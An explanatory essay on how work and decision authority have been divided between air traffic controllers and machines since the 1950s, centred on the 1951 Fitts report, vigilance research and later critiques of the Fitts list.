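# People and computers in air traffic control since the 1950s: who decides?

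## How was air traffic controlled when radar arrived?

Air traffic controllers work on the ground to keep aircraft safely apart and put them in order, both along their routes and around airports. In the United States, Archie League is usually considered the first controller. In 1929 he was directing aircraft at the St. Louis airport with a red flag and a checkered one. Controllers began handling flights between airports in December 1935, using telephones, maps and blackboards. Radar came after the Second World War, and computers from 1956. Each new machine raised the question of how much of the work to hand over to it. Engineers and psychologists use the term function allocation for deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines. Decision authority is the right to choose an action and put it into effect, including the right to overrule another's choice. A machine can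 do a great deal of work without having any decision authority, as a desk calculator does.

In the summer of 1950, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University began studying air traffic control for the American government. They first visited centres and towers to see how control worked at the time. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), then proposed what people and machines should each do.

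### Separation on paper

A controller's first concern is separation, the minimum distance, height or time between two aircraft. David Israel, an engineering student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent about fifty hours at the Boston control centre for his thesis. *The Application of a High-Speed Digital Computer* (Israel, 1952) describes the separation rules then in force. Two aircraft flying by instruments on the same airway, a route marked by radio beams, had to be at least 1,000 feet apart in height, or at least ten minutes' flying time apart if they were at the same height. An airliner of the late 1930s, cruising at up to 180 miles an hour, would cover up to thirty miles in ten minutes.

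Israel attributed these wide margins mainly to poor navigation aids and the limits of altimeters and airspeed indicators. In cloud, a pilot knew his exact position only at fixes, points where beams crossed or a radio marker lay below. The fixes at which pilots had to report were fifteen to twenty minutes apart, and between them a controller could only estimate where an aircraft was. All this applied to flights under instrument rules. In clear weather, a pilot could choose his own path between airports and keep his own distance from other aircraft, without the centres' involvement.

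An aircraft cannot stop and wait, so controllers had to plan ahead to keep aircraft apart. They issued clearances, which authorised each flight to fly a stated route, height or heading. If every pilot kept to his clearance, no two aircraft should meet. Before issuing one, the controller looked for conflicts, which are predicted losses of separation if nobody acts. He found them by reading flight strips, slips of paper that each carried one flight's plan and clearances. A centre kept a board for each reporting fix, and an assistant wrote out a strip for every fix a flight would pass, with the expected time and height. If two strips on one board both showed 7,000 feet, one at 10.05 and the other at 10.11, the six-minute gap was too short, so the controller had to give one of the aircraft another height or delay it.

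Five to ten neighbouring boards made up a sector, the block of airspace for which one controller or small team is responsible. Several sectors made up an area. The country had 26 areas, each with its own centre. The centres handled en route control, which covers aircraft cruising between airports. Airport towers handled terminal control, which covers aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport area. The Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), the federal agency at the time, ran the centres and the towers at major airports.

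### One flight in 1950

Fitts and colleagues traced step by step how a private pilot's instrument flight from one city to another moves through the air traffic control system.

The pilot begins by filing a flight plan, which gives his route, height, speed and destination. He can telephone it to the centre himself, or leave it with the airport tower or one of the CAA's radio stations, whose staff will pass it on by telephone. At the centre an assistant controller copies it down and puts it in a "suspense" file, where it may stay for an hour or more.

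When he is ready to leave, the pilot asks for his clearance, this time through the tower. The controller of the first sector takes out the plan and compares it with the other flights he knows about. If the route crosses another sector, he usually walks over to ask which heights are free there. If it enters another centre's area, he or his senior telephones that centre, and the controllers there make the same check. He can clear the whole flight in light traffic, but when traffic is heavy he may clear only the first part, and the pilot must call again from a named fix for the rest. The controller telephones the clearance to the tower, and the tower controller passes it to the pilot. The pilot can accept it, but if he rejects it, the whole exchange starts again.

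Once the pilot has accepted the clearance, the controller writes it in code on a strip and places the strip on the board under the first fix. When the aircraft takes off, the tower controller telephones the time to the centre. From then on, the controller directing the flight usually does not hear the pilot's voice. At each fix the pilot radios his position and the time to the nearest CAA radio station, and the operator there telephones the centre. The controller then corrects the strip and moves it to the next column. Near the edge of the sector he passes the strip to the next controller, and at the edge of the area he hands the flight over to the neighbouring centre by telephone.

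At the approach fix, which may be as much as twenty miles from the destination, the pilot speaks directly to a controller again. An approach controller in the tower brings him down towards the runway, a local controller takes him through the landing, and a ground controller guides him along the taxiways. The tower telephones the landing time to the centre, where the controller takes the strip off the board.

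Nobody in this chain had all the information. The pilot knew his height, his fuel and the weather around him, but little about the other traffic. The sector controller had the plans and reports of all nearby instrument flights, but only as of the last telephone call. Tower controllers could see the airport unless cloud blocked their view. The radio operators made no decisions, but what the controller knew about the traffic depended on how quickly and accurately they relayed messages.

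Authority was also divided. The sector controller chose the clearance, but the regulations made the pilot responsible for the safety of the aircraft, and the pilot could refuse it. Because of this, centre staff began some clearances with the words "ARTC (air route traffic control) advises". The local controller's instructions in the tower were also mainly advisory, though pilots seldom refused them. Controllers' decisions could even conflict with each other. For example, a local controller might turn a departing aircraft into space that the approach controller wanted for an arrival.

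For the same study, an assistant asked sixty controllers, 35 in centres and 25 in towers, what was slowing them down. In the centres, 34 of the 35 named delays in communication. They told him that it commonly took four minutes to get through to another centre, and up to twelve when an airline office or other agency relayed the message. In twelve minutes, an aircraft flying at 180 miles an hour covers 36 miles, more than the 30 miles between it and the aircraft behind. These times are controllers' estimates, and people asked about bottlenecks tend to remember the bad days, but such near-unanimity in answer to an open question is hard to dismiss. Controllers also agreed that communication was usually the first thing to break down when traffic reached saturation. At busy times they used their headsets less and shouted instead, although the headsets could reach any colleague in the centre.

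### What radar showed and what it left out

Radar showed controllers an aircraft's actual position instead of its expected one. The CAA opened a demonstration radar tower in 1946 and began to install its first airport surveillance radars around 1950, according to *Air Traffic Control*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the American system today. Radar came later for en route traffic than for terminals. By 1955 the Washington centre was using surplus Navy display equipment.

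Radar showed controllers where aircraft were, which let them direct aircraft by vectoring. The controller gives the pilot one heading after another until the aircraft is in line behind the one ahead. Before vectoring, controllers usually handled a crowd of arrivals in bad weather by stacking them at 1,000-foot intervals, flying racetrack patterns over one radio marker. Controllers usually moved only one aircraft at a time between levels, and the waits could occasionally run to several hours. They could lengthen an aircraft's path only in large steps, by a full turn or a flight to another fix, whereas a change of heading can add a small distance. Vectoring was already in use in Chicago and on the Berlin airlift, and Fitts and colleagues called the results highly encouraging.

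The radar screen showed each aircraft as a blip, a spot of light without a name or a height. To identify an aircraft, a controller would ask its pilot to turn around and then look for the blip that reversed direction. James Niland, a former FAA official, described this procedure in *Air Traffic Control by Electronics* (Electronics World, 1960). He wrote that it took only minutes, but that minutes were precious with fast-moving aircraft. Controllers still relied on the flight strip and the pilot's reports for height.

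Once controllers had identified an aircraft on radar, they kept track of it with a "shrimp boat", a small pointed marker that represented one flight. A controller named J. V. Tighe had first developed the markers to be pushed across a map as position reports came in. At the Washington centre the radar picture lay flat, and controllers slid plastic shrimp boats over it to follow the blips. The radar showed where each aircraft was, but controllers relied on the markers to tell which flight it was, so if they fell behind in moving them, the markers no longer matched the blips.

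In the 1950 survey, 20 of the 25 tower controllers asked for radar. Only 12 of the 35 centre controllers wanted some kind of radar display of traffic, and just three mentioned having each aircraft's identity on it, and two its height. Most wanted more experience with radar before saying what they needed from it. The FAA did not finish adding identity and height to the screens of its en route centres until August 1975.

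### Traffic spacing on the Berlin airlift

Aircraft that take off at the right intervals may still need this steering to arrive at the right intervals. The Berlin airlift of 1948 and 1949 was a hard test of spacing aircraft by timetable. American and British aircraft supplied the western part of the city through narrow air corridors while Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways. Crews took off three or four minutes apart. Fitts and a colleague, G. E. Long, observed the operation in 1948 and interviewed pilots, controllers and operations staff. As Fitts and colleagues later recounted, the two concluded that the chief limit on traffic was the pilots' inability to hold that spacing along the corridors. Almost all the airlift's personnel agreed, and did not blame the radar or the control at the Berlin end.

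This evidence comes from observation and questioning, not from measured gaps, but arithmetic supports it. On an hour's flight, a pilot who flies five per cent faster than the one ahead gains about three minutes, enough to close a three-minute gap. Fitts and colleagues inferred that take-off schedules can reduce crowding among arrivals but cannot, on their own, deliver aircraft to a runway one or two minutes apart, so controllers near the runway would still have to put them in order.

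The psychologists therefore expected the greatest gains of the next decade to come from better terminal control. They reasoned that new navigation aids would let pilots in many areas keep to their routes and times largely by themselves, while the runway would remain the one small space that every aircraft had to use. This conclusion is slightly odd, because staff at the operation they drew it from placed the bottleneck in the corridors.

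### The plan for an automatic system

Washington already had a larger plan, prepared by Special Committee 31 of the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics (RTCA), an association of government and industry bodies concerned with aviation radio. The committee's report appeared in May 1948 and laid out the development of American air traffic control for the next fifteen years. According to *The American Plan for Air Traffic Control* (1951), the Air Coordinating Committee, which recommended aviation policy across government departments, had requested the report. Hotz's *All-weather Airways Program Backed By Military-civil Groups* (1948) put the plan's cost at $1,112,800,000. *System of air navigation and traffic control* (1949) rated existing systems at 40 per cent against the RTCA's own principles and put the highest obtainable rating at probably 70 per cent.

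Time's *Omnirange to Guide Them*, which reported the CAA's intentions, gives the clearest picture of how automatic the final system was to be. New radio beacons and blind-landing devices would serve for a "transitional" period. After that, each aircraft would follow its own track in space, divided into blocks like a railway line. A signal on the instrument board would tell the pilot whether the block ahead was clear and whether the aircraft behind was too close. The CAA expected to have everything in use by 1963 for $1.1 billion, the same date and cost as in the RTCA plan. The article did not describe what controllers would do, but the cockpit signal would tell pilots whether the space ahead was free, which a sector controller in 1950 worked out from his strips.

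Some of the equipment for this had not yet even been designed. The Air Navigation Development Board was responsible for developing it. According to the foreword to the Civil Aeronautics Administration's *Evaluation of the Rho/Theta Transponder System*, the Departments of Defense and Commerce had set up the Board in 1948 to build a common system for military and civil aircraft. A new Airways Modernization Board took over its functions in October 1957 (FAA, 2022). The earlier Board paid for the psychologists' study. Fitts and colleagues told it that anyone who decides to build a machine for some operation has usually already judged that the machine will outdo a person in quality, speed or reliability, and that there were as yet few rules for making that judgement.

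## What did the 1951 report say people and machines should each do?

The ten psychologists belonged to a young field that Americans then called human engineering, the study of how to design machines for the people who use them. One of the ten, Alphonse Chapanis, had done some of the field's earliest work during the war. As Roscoe recalls in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997), pilots of several military aircraft kept raising the wheels instead of the flaps after landing, and in 1943 Chapanis worked out that this was because the two controls were side by side and almost identical. Pilots stopped making the mistake once a small rubber-tyred wheel was fitted to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the end of the flap control.

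Chapanis had improved a control that pilots would go on using. Fitts and colleagues thought that helping engineers decide what equipment to build in the first place might be an even more important aim for their field. In Chapter III of their report, they therefore asked how people and machines should divide the work of air traffic control.

### Four possible systems

They began with four ways of dividing the work, from the least human participation to the most.

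Under full automation, machines would control the traffic and fly the aircraft, and people would only build and maintain the machines. The psychologists cited automatic doors, traffic signals and dial telephones as signs that society was already moving this way.

Automatic control with human monitoring would use similar equipment, but people would watch it for faults. The equipment would sometimes break down, as telephone exchanges did when a tube burnt out or a wire deteriorated. The people watching would then have to notice the trouble and control the traffic themselves.

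In semi-automatic control, machines would still do most of the work, but people would perform the critical functions that call for reasoning, judgement, planning and decisions. They would do this every day, not only in emergencies.

The last possibility was close to 1950 practice. Controllers would still assess the traffic, make the decisions and issue the instructions, but with help from computers and better displays and communication links.

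Fitts and colleagues listed these systems only to show the range, and warned that they might not all be equally feasible or desirable. In the report's opening summary, they reduced the four to two: an automatic system monitored by a person, and a system in which well-equipped people kept primary responsibility. In practice, the choice in 1951 was between these two. The long-term plan in Washington pointed towards automatic control, and an engineer who wants to keep a person in an automatic system usually has that person monitor it.

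### Why machines should watch people

Automatic control with a human monitor looks like the cautious option, because the machine does the routine work and a person stands by in case it fails. Fitts and colleagues thought that it often would not work. Their argument has five steps:

1. Machines break down, so a person must be ready to take over the critical functions of control.
2. He cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency unless he understands the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it.
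3. He must therefore stay alert and informed the whole time, and not just when something goes wrong.
4. In tasks with long periods of inactivity, people become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep.
5. Monitoring is therefore one of the worst kinds of work to give to someone who has to stay alert.

An alarm could wake a monitor when the equipment failed, but he would still have to find out where every aircraft was and where it was going. The psychologists concluded that even if a system forced him to pay attention, his first reactions might be far from adequate.

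They cited Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge in England, for the claim about inattention. The Royal Air Force had asked him to study why its radar observers were missing German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on research relevant to tank crews, the observers were well trained and had every reason to do their best, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched.

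Mackworth devised a laboratory task that consisted almost entirely of watching. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face, one equal step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, and the participant had to report each skip.

Some participants watched for one hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. In two other conditions, participants watched for two hours while attending to something else. In one, they waited for instructions by telephone, but the only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. In the other, a second board showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and participants were warned to expect more skips then.

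Participants missed more skips after the first half-hour and did not recover during the watch. Shalev calls the fall in performance drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 per cent after thirty minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break restored performance completely. The people waiting for the telephone did worse overall but improved sharply once the message came. The warning about the danger zone had no effect.

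Many later experiments confirmed the decline, but researchers still dispute its cause. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, gives three possible explanations. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop paying attention to the display. An undetected fault in a control system is equally dangerous whatever the cause, though the remedies might differ.

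A pointer on a blank dial is also very different from an air traffic display. The experiment was probably too easy, because a reliable automatic system would fail far less often than once every hundred seconds, and people are worse at detecting rare signals. It may also have been too dull. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports later experiments in which people watched complicated displays with between 6 and 36 sources of signals. Their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they still missed signals. But in another experiment, people who had to watch three displays at once got worse from the first signal. It is therefore hard to predict from the clock test how quickly a controller's attention would fade.

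Mackworth's participants only had to notice something, not take charge afterwards, so his results support the claim about inattention but not the claim that a monitor needs to know the recent traffic. A supervisor could prevent much of the inattention by changing the monitors every half-hour, but each new monitor would know less about the traffic than the one he replaced.

The report's best support for the claim about recent traffic is in a later chapter, on communication. Fitts and colleagues observed that a novice in a control tower finds about 99 per cent of the radio messages unintelligible, while the controller acts on them with little apparent difficulty. The controller can do this because he already knows roughly which aircraft are in the air, when they should arrive and what they will ask for. Air Force researchers had found that between 75 and 90 per cent of what pilots told the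 tower was redundant. A trained monitor would understand the language better than a novice, but if he had not been following the traffic, he too would not know which aircraft to expect. The psychologists did not draw this connection, and experimenters tested takeovers by controllers only later.

The 1951 report concluded that the usual arrangement should be reversed, so that "in general machines should monitor humans". It called for equipment that would make it impossible for anyone in an aircraft or on the ground to break a basic safety rule, for example by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Its model was the railways, where people had long kept the traffic moving while the task of preventing collisions fell mainly to automatic machines. Roscoe, who had read a draft of the report, wrote in 1997 that this "once radical notion" had become a cornerstone of system design.

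A machine that can make a clearance impossible has narrow decision authority, because it can overrule the controller's choice but does not make another one for him. The comparison with railways is weaker here, since a train stopped by a signal is usually safe on the track, whereas an aircraft without a clearance keeps flying and somebody has to find it another path quickly. The machine would also depend on the people who adjusted and repaired it. Fitts and colleagues pointed out that a mistake in maintenance or calibration can have the same consequences as a mistake by an operator, so automatic equipment would not remove every source of human error.

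They were more confident in some parts of the report than in others. In Chapter III they made the "unqualified assertion" that people should not bear the primary responsibility for safety. But in their research recommendations, they treated the idea that people cannot monitor automatic equipment efficiently as only a hypothesis, and proposed testing it with surveys of power plants and military lookout posts, where people already worked as monitors. They also conceded that people watched over electrical substations, and that in some special cases a person might be a more dependable monitor than a machine. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee responsible for the study, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute the view that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines". He thought research could settle the matter.

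In 1951 there was good evidence that attention fades in dull tasks. The argument about what a person needs to know before taking over was sensible, but no experiment with controllers supported it, so "hypothesis" was the better word.

The psychologists drew two rules for designers from this, and considered both well supported. People's tasks should keep them active, because activity helps them stay alert, follow the situation and maintain their skills. The tasks should also be interesting in themselves, or people will become less efficient. The psychologists admitted that there was no simple set of rules for making a job interesting.

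### The eleven statements

Knowing that a person should be active does not tell a designer which tasks to give him. For that, Fitts and colleagues compared what people and machines did well, and ended with eleven short statements. This became known as the Fitts list. It is still a usual starting point for work on function allocation, according to de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, although many later researchers have criticised the whole idea of such a comparison. In slightly different words, the statements are:

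| People appear to be better at | Present-day machines appear to be better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast to a signal, and exerting large forces smoothly and accurately |
| Perceiving patterns in what they see or hear | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing their procedures | Holding information for a short time and then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part when they need it | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
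| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The evidence for these statements was uneven. Researchers had measured the senses well. On a dark night the human eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away. To measure reaction times in the air, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see either the instruments or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they saw the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they saw the ground. An automatic pilot would respond much faster.

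Other statements were closer to everyday observation. Fitts and colleagues called a person "a one-channel computer" who can work effectively on only one difficult problem at a time. They thought the only way around this limit was to add people. They also noted that controllers often asked pilots to confirm critical information, because it is hard to be sure that someone has noticed and remembered a particular fact.

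Deduction means working out what follows from given rules, and induction means forming a new general principle from many observations. Much of a controller's work with flight strips was deduction. A machine could find every gap between aircraft that was too short under the ten-minute rule, but only after somebody had built the rule into it. The psychologists made the same point about flexibility, writing that a machine could try only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for.

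Judgement was the hardest ability to define, and the report called it "nebulous". It explained judgement mainly as a use of memory. A controller may face an emergency that is not exactly like any he has seen, but he can draw on similar cases he has seen or heard about. No machine of the time could do this. But the report concluded that a system needs people who can exercise judgement to the extent that designers have failed to turn every operation into a logical, fixed procedure. This defence of the controller is weaker than it first appears, because it gives him whatever is left after engineers have written rules for everything else, and his share would shrink as the rules improved.

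The authors qualified their claims with the words "appear" and "present-day", and said that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would be able to build. They described some of their answers as little better than informed opinion, and asked for much more specific information about how people perform different tasks. They left out costs, though they recognised that any real decision would have to balance safety and efficiency against money. As de Winter and Dodou point out, the authors meant to make general statements about future systems, and the engineers who later treated the list as a kind of gospel went further than the authors had.

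Thomas Gordon, a University of Chicago psychologist outside the group, read a draft and objected that people's actions depend on many things besides the information they receive. He argued that human engineers should therefore not rely only on a "machine" model of behaviour. Viteles quoted this objection approvingly in the foreword.

The report contains two versions of the list. The version in the summary has twelve statements because it counts speed and power as separate abilities, and it lists "memory" in place of judgement. This was probably a slip, because the same version already includes long-term storage, and the chapter discusses judgement and recall under a single heading. An official who read only the summary would not have found judgement on the list, although it was one of the strongest reasons for leaving decisions to people.

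### Who should decide

Fitts and colleagues treated responsibility for decisions separately from ability at a task, and only as a matter between people. Their main principle was that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide. They added that this person should decide close to the source of the information, to reduce reliance on long communication links.

Under this rule, pilots should make the immediate decisions about flying and navigation, and controllers, who have a wider view of the traffic, should plan and coordinate its flow. Both should have all possible help with analysis and calculation, from other people or from machines. The psychologists acknowledged that very little research existed to guide such divisions of work, and that the division between pilots and controllers would be especially hard to test.

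The principle becomes awkward if it also applies to machines, because a computer that held every flight plan and radar position would be better informed about the traffic than any controller. The controller would still have better judgement, so other things would not be equal, but the principle alone gives no reason to prefer him.

A second principle was to share the work evenly. A pilot landing on instruments is very busy, and either of two recent methods could relieve him of part of his work. A radar operator on the ground could follow the approach and tell him which heading and rate of descent to fly, or a computer in the aircraft, the Zero Reader, could show him from moment to moment how to bank and pitch.

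The psychologists were less certain how people and machines compare when there is too much work. Some people do well under extreme stress, but others break down, and machines can break down too. Automatic telephone exchanges had failed completely under the load in disasters, when informed observers believed human operators could have put at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues suggested that people might therefore cope better with overload in some ways, especially where flexibility helps. They strongly doubted that this was a general rule, and proposed checking it against records from floods, partial power failures and wartime. The early breakdown of communication in busy centres was a reason for caution.

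Even a machine that works perfectly can make people worse at their jobs. The report gives the example of a pilot who relies on his autopilot and loses some of his skill in flying by hand, or who always uses automatic landing equipment and can no longer land well without it. He will then need special training for emergencies. This also complicates any plan for a person to take over from a failed machine, because he may be out of practice as well as unaware of the current traffic.

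Equipment that is not automatic can also have this effect. Most centres had recently installed new boards for the flight strips, with the controller on one side and his assistant on the other. The assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing, so he could not give much help or learn the job by watching. Two chief controllers said that none of their assistants was ready for promotion, though some had been assistants for over two years. The older boards had allowed assistants to learn at work, but the authors thought that the CAA might soon have to set up special schools for controllers.

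### What controllers would give to machines

The complaints about the boards came from the survey of sixty controllers. Bryce Hartman, the assistant who carried it out, visited eleven cities and interviewed only chief controllers and senior controllers who supervised a watch. He asked each what was slowing the system, what equipment they would like, and which of their staff's tasks machines could do as well or better.

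Thirty-four centre controllers (97 per cent) complained about communication. Of these, 32 mentioned delays in relaying information, and only three mentioned errors in relaying it. Centre staff most wanted a direct radio channel to the aircraft, which 26 of them requested.

When Hartman asked about machines, the centre controllers mostly named clerical work:

| Task that a machine could do as well or better | Number of the 35 centre controllers who named it |
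|---|---|
| Posting flight information on the boards | 18 (52%) |
| Calculating and estimating | 16 (46%) |
| Coordinating information | 10 (29%) |
| Reporting and recording positions | 8 (23%) |
| Copying flight strips | 7 (20%) |
| Issuing standard instructions to aircraft | 6 (17%) |
| Warning of collisions | 1 (3%) |
| Detecting errors | 1 (3%) |

Almost half of the 25 in the towers could not think of any task a machine should take over. Five suggested push-button messages to aircraft, and five suggested automatic posting of flight strips.

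The controllers' answers fit the machine side of the Fitts list quite well, since posting is routine and estimating is calculation, but they do not fit the proposal that machines should monitor people. The psychologists most wanted machines to warn of collisions and detect errors, but each of these tasks occurred to only one person in the centres.

The other 34 were not necessarily against them. Hartman asked open questions and counted what people mentioned, so a low number may only show that few had thought of the idea. Seventeen of the 35 centre controllers asked for mechanical interlocks, which some centres already had. These were matching panels of lights in a centre and a tower that showed which heights were free in the stack of aircraft waiting to land. Controllers still chose the heights, but an interlock made it harder for two of them to assign the same one. These 17 therefore wanted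 a device that guarded against one kind of mistake, even if they would not have described it as a machine that monitored them.

Hartman reported that the centre staff generally thought machines could handle some routine operations, but that planning and decision-making could not be mechanised. He didn't say how many held this view, and it came from senior people whose own work was largely planning and deciding. The view was also not quite universal, because three of the 35 listed the automatic issuing of clearances among the equipment they wanted.

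## Is comparing people with machines a sound way to divide the work?

A designer can turn the eleven statements into a procedure by breaking a job into tasks, working out which ability each task needs, and giving the task to a person or a machine according to the column that lists that ability. Many engineers came to use the list as a design rule, which was more than its authors had intended.

People later nicknamed the rule MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". The earliest use that de Winter and Dodou found dates from 1970, and the name became more common in the 1980s. Others, including Chapanis in 1960 and the US Department of Defense in 1987, published variations and extensions. In 1962 Fitts himself wrote that he had fallen into a "trap" by trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

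His doubts had little effect on practice. When researchers collected practitioners' opinions for a review in 1997, the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for function allocation. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, complained that the problem had seen little progress in more than sixty years. *Function Allocation* (2025), a literature review from the Idaho National Laboratory presented at a conference on nuclear plant control, revisits the Fitts list in a search for methods that suit modern technology.

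To explain why the list has lasted, de Winter and Dodou treat it as a scientific theory and judge it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for their models: plausible assumptions, an adequate explanation, interpretability, simplicity, a good description of known cases, and the ability to generalise to new ones. They conclude that the list meets all six. But they also say that the purpose of such a theory is to explain allocations that designers have already made, not to guide engineering decisions. So even if their defence is completely right, a designer could still lack a sound rule for dividing the work.

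### Which statements machines have overtaken

A list of what "present-day machines" do badly is bound to become outdated. Sheridan, an engineer who had long studied automation, called Fitts's list "well out of date" in *Automation as alien* (2014), an article for air traffic staff. His reason was that sensors and computers had clearly surpassed people in many of the abilities Fitts had listed as human strengths.

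Four of the six statements in the human column no longer hold as general claims. Electronic detectors can register a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. By 2011, computers had surpassed people at some kinds of pattern perception, at least under certain conditions, and de Winter and Dodou give face recognition and lip-reading as examples. They also mention a computer that beat people at answering general-knowledge questions, which requires recalling the relevant fact from a very large store. The biggest change is in inductive reasoning. The 1951 authors wrote that nobody had built a machine capable of it, but machine-learning programs now routinely form general rules from examples.

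Whether people improvise and judge better than machines now depends on the task. By 2000, statistical prediction was competing with expert judgement. As of 2026, software agents based on language models can try one approach to a problem and, if it fails, switch to another that no designer specified. They can also use similar cases to work out a new one, which is roughly how the 1951 report explained judgement. This does not prove that such an agent would handle an emergency in a busy sector better than a controller, but designers can no longer assume that it wouldn't on the basis of a general statement about machines.

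The five statements in the machine column still hold for conventional computers. They hold less well for the newest programs, which are somewhat more flexible but somewhat less consistent. A language model, for example, may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

The design rule's answers therefore keep changing. Sanchez, Krumbholz and Silva give the example of steering a tractor in *Controller-Automation Interaction in NextGen*, written around 2009 at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation. People had steered better ten years earlier, but satellite guidance had since become significantly more accurate than manual driving. De Winter and Dodou nevertheless think the list generalises well over time, because people in highly automated systems still look after the bigger picture, as the list would predict. That was a reasonable description in 2011, though it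 supports the list's broad pattern better than its individual statements.

### Jordan's objection to comparing at all

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that comparing people with machines was itself the mistake. He accepted the facts in all the existing lists but objected to the conclusions drawn from them. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, and these are usually terms for machines, such as signals, storage and computation. Once somebody has described a task exactly in such terms, an engineer can in principle build a machine to do it better, so a system needs people less the more comparable they are to machines. Jordan concluded that designers who rely on such comparisons will try to remove people altogether, and that they should instead let people and machines complement each other.

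Fitts had seen the same difficulty a year earlier. He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, from which engineers could presumably build a device. If nobody could build one, this only showed how much psychologists still had to learn.

On explanatory adequacy, De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 list did not reduce a person to a machine, because it credited people with abilities, including induction, that nobody could then describe mechanically. This is a fair reading of the 1951 report, but machine learning has weakened it as a defence of the rule. Engineers can now train a program on examples without understanding how people do the task, a possibility that Fitts left out of his argument. A machine may therefore take over a task that nobody can describe exactly.

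One problem with Jordan's alternative is that it also depends on a comparison. He described people as flexible but inconsistent, and machines as consistent but inflexible, which De Winter and Dodou point out is a shorter form of the Fitts list. Jordan concluded instead that the differences between people and machines are a reason to combine them. This is a useful correction, but a designer can't use it to decide which tasks to automate. De Winter and Dodou make this complaint about theories of complementarity in general, and add that such theories are hard to test.

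Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that comparisons between people and machines have always rested on technological premises, so they have rarely favoured people. In their view, designers treat variation in how people work as a defect, although no system would function without it. Procedures and equipment never quite fit real working conditions, so people adjust what they do to compensate.

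This criticism is only partly fair to the 1951 report. The psychologists put improvisation in the human column and asked for work that would keep people active and interested. Hollnagel and Dekker also attribute to Fitts the remark that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", which apparently comes from Viteles's foreword. Their argument applies better to engineers who used the two columns and ignored the rest of the report. It also identifies something the columns miss, since people often show their flexibility in small adjustments that nobody has recorded as a task.

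### When the workload changes

A sector may be quiet at noon and crowded an hour later. A designer who assigns each task once, to whichever of the person or the computer is generally better at it, makes no allowance for this. William Rouse, an engineer, wrote in 1994 that frustration with the MABA-MABA approach had led to the question of why a task that either could do acceptably should always belong to the same one.

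Tasks can move between people and computers during work in two ways. With adaptable automation, the person changes the settings. With adaptive automation, the system changes by itself when a measurement, such as traffic density, passes a set value. The software then controls who does what, a kind of decision authority that the eleven statements do not cover.

Sheridan explains why this is difficult. An overloaded controller might welcome the help, but the system would need a quick, reliable measure of his workload, and designers would have to decide how long it should wait before taking over. If designers take people out of the decision too often, those people may lose track of the situation or rely too much on the automation. In 2014, nearly all aviation automation was still adaptable.

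Critics say the list leaves out many things, including changing workload, fatigue, motivation, differences between individuals and the organisation in which people work. De Winter and Dodou reply that no useful theory includes everything. They find the list's central assumption plausible, which is that designers automate a function when a machine performs it better, and they count the list's simplicity in its favour. They argue that more detailed models tend to apply to fewer situations, and that researchers have tested many of them only in laboratories. One such model calculates a driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road, to time the messages that appear in the car. De Winter and Dodou doubt that the exact number it produces would be valid on a real road.

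Adding variables does not necessarily improve a model, but this does not justify a permanent division of work between people and computers. A designer could use the list to find tasks that either a person or a computer can do well enough, and let the controller decide from hour to hour which of them to hand to the computer.

### How automation changes the work that remains

Jordan doubted the comparison, and Rouse doubted that its result should be permanent. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject a more basic assumption of allocating tasks by a list, which is that a machine can replace a person in one task while the rest of the job stays the same. They argue that this "substitution" does not happen, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore want designers to stop asking whether people or machines should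 do each task and instead ask "How do we make them get along together?"

For example, Hollnagel and Dekker recount a study in which Richard Cook and Woods watched anaesthetic teams adapt to new equipment for monitoring patients during heart bypass operations. The teams needed to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, but the equipment did not show these clearly unless somebody prepared it. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, set the sensors to zero and called up one particular window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to create it again every time. A list of the team's tasks written before the equipment arrived could not have included this work.

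Automation can also change how well people do a task they are still supposed to share with it. Sanchez and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants had to detect system failures. Those with a highly reliable automated aid gave more correct responses than those without one. But when the aid missed a failure, those without it were significantly better at detecting the failure. A designer who had measured how well people detected failures before introducing the aid would therefore have overestimated how well they would detect the ones it missed.

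Some of the new work comes from having two parties. *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* distinguishes taskwork, the activities that achieve the goal, from teamwork, the activities that coordinate whoever is doing them. Dividing taskwork always creates teamwork, and each person or machine must be able to manage its whole share of both. A list that considers tasks one at a time leaves this out.

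De Winter and Dodou respond that the 1951 report warned about lost skills and unprepared human monitors long before these became standard criticisms of automation. It did, but the warnings are in the surrounding chapter, so an engineer who uses only the two columns will not see them.

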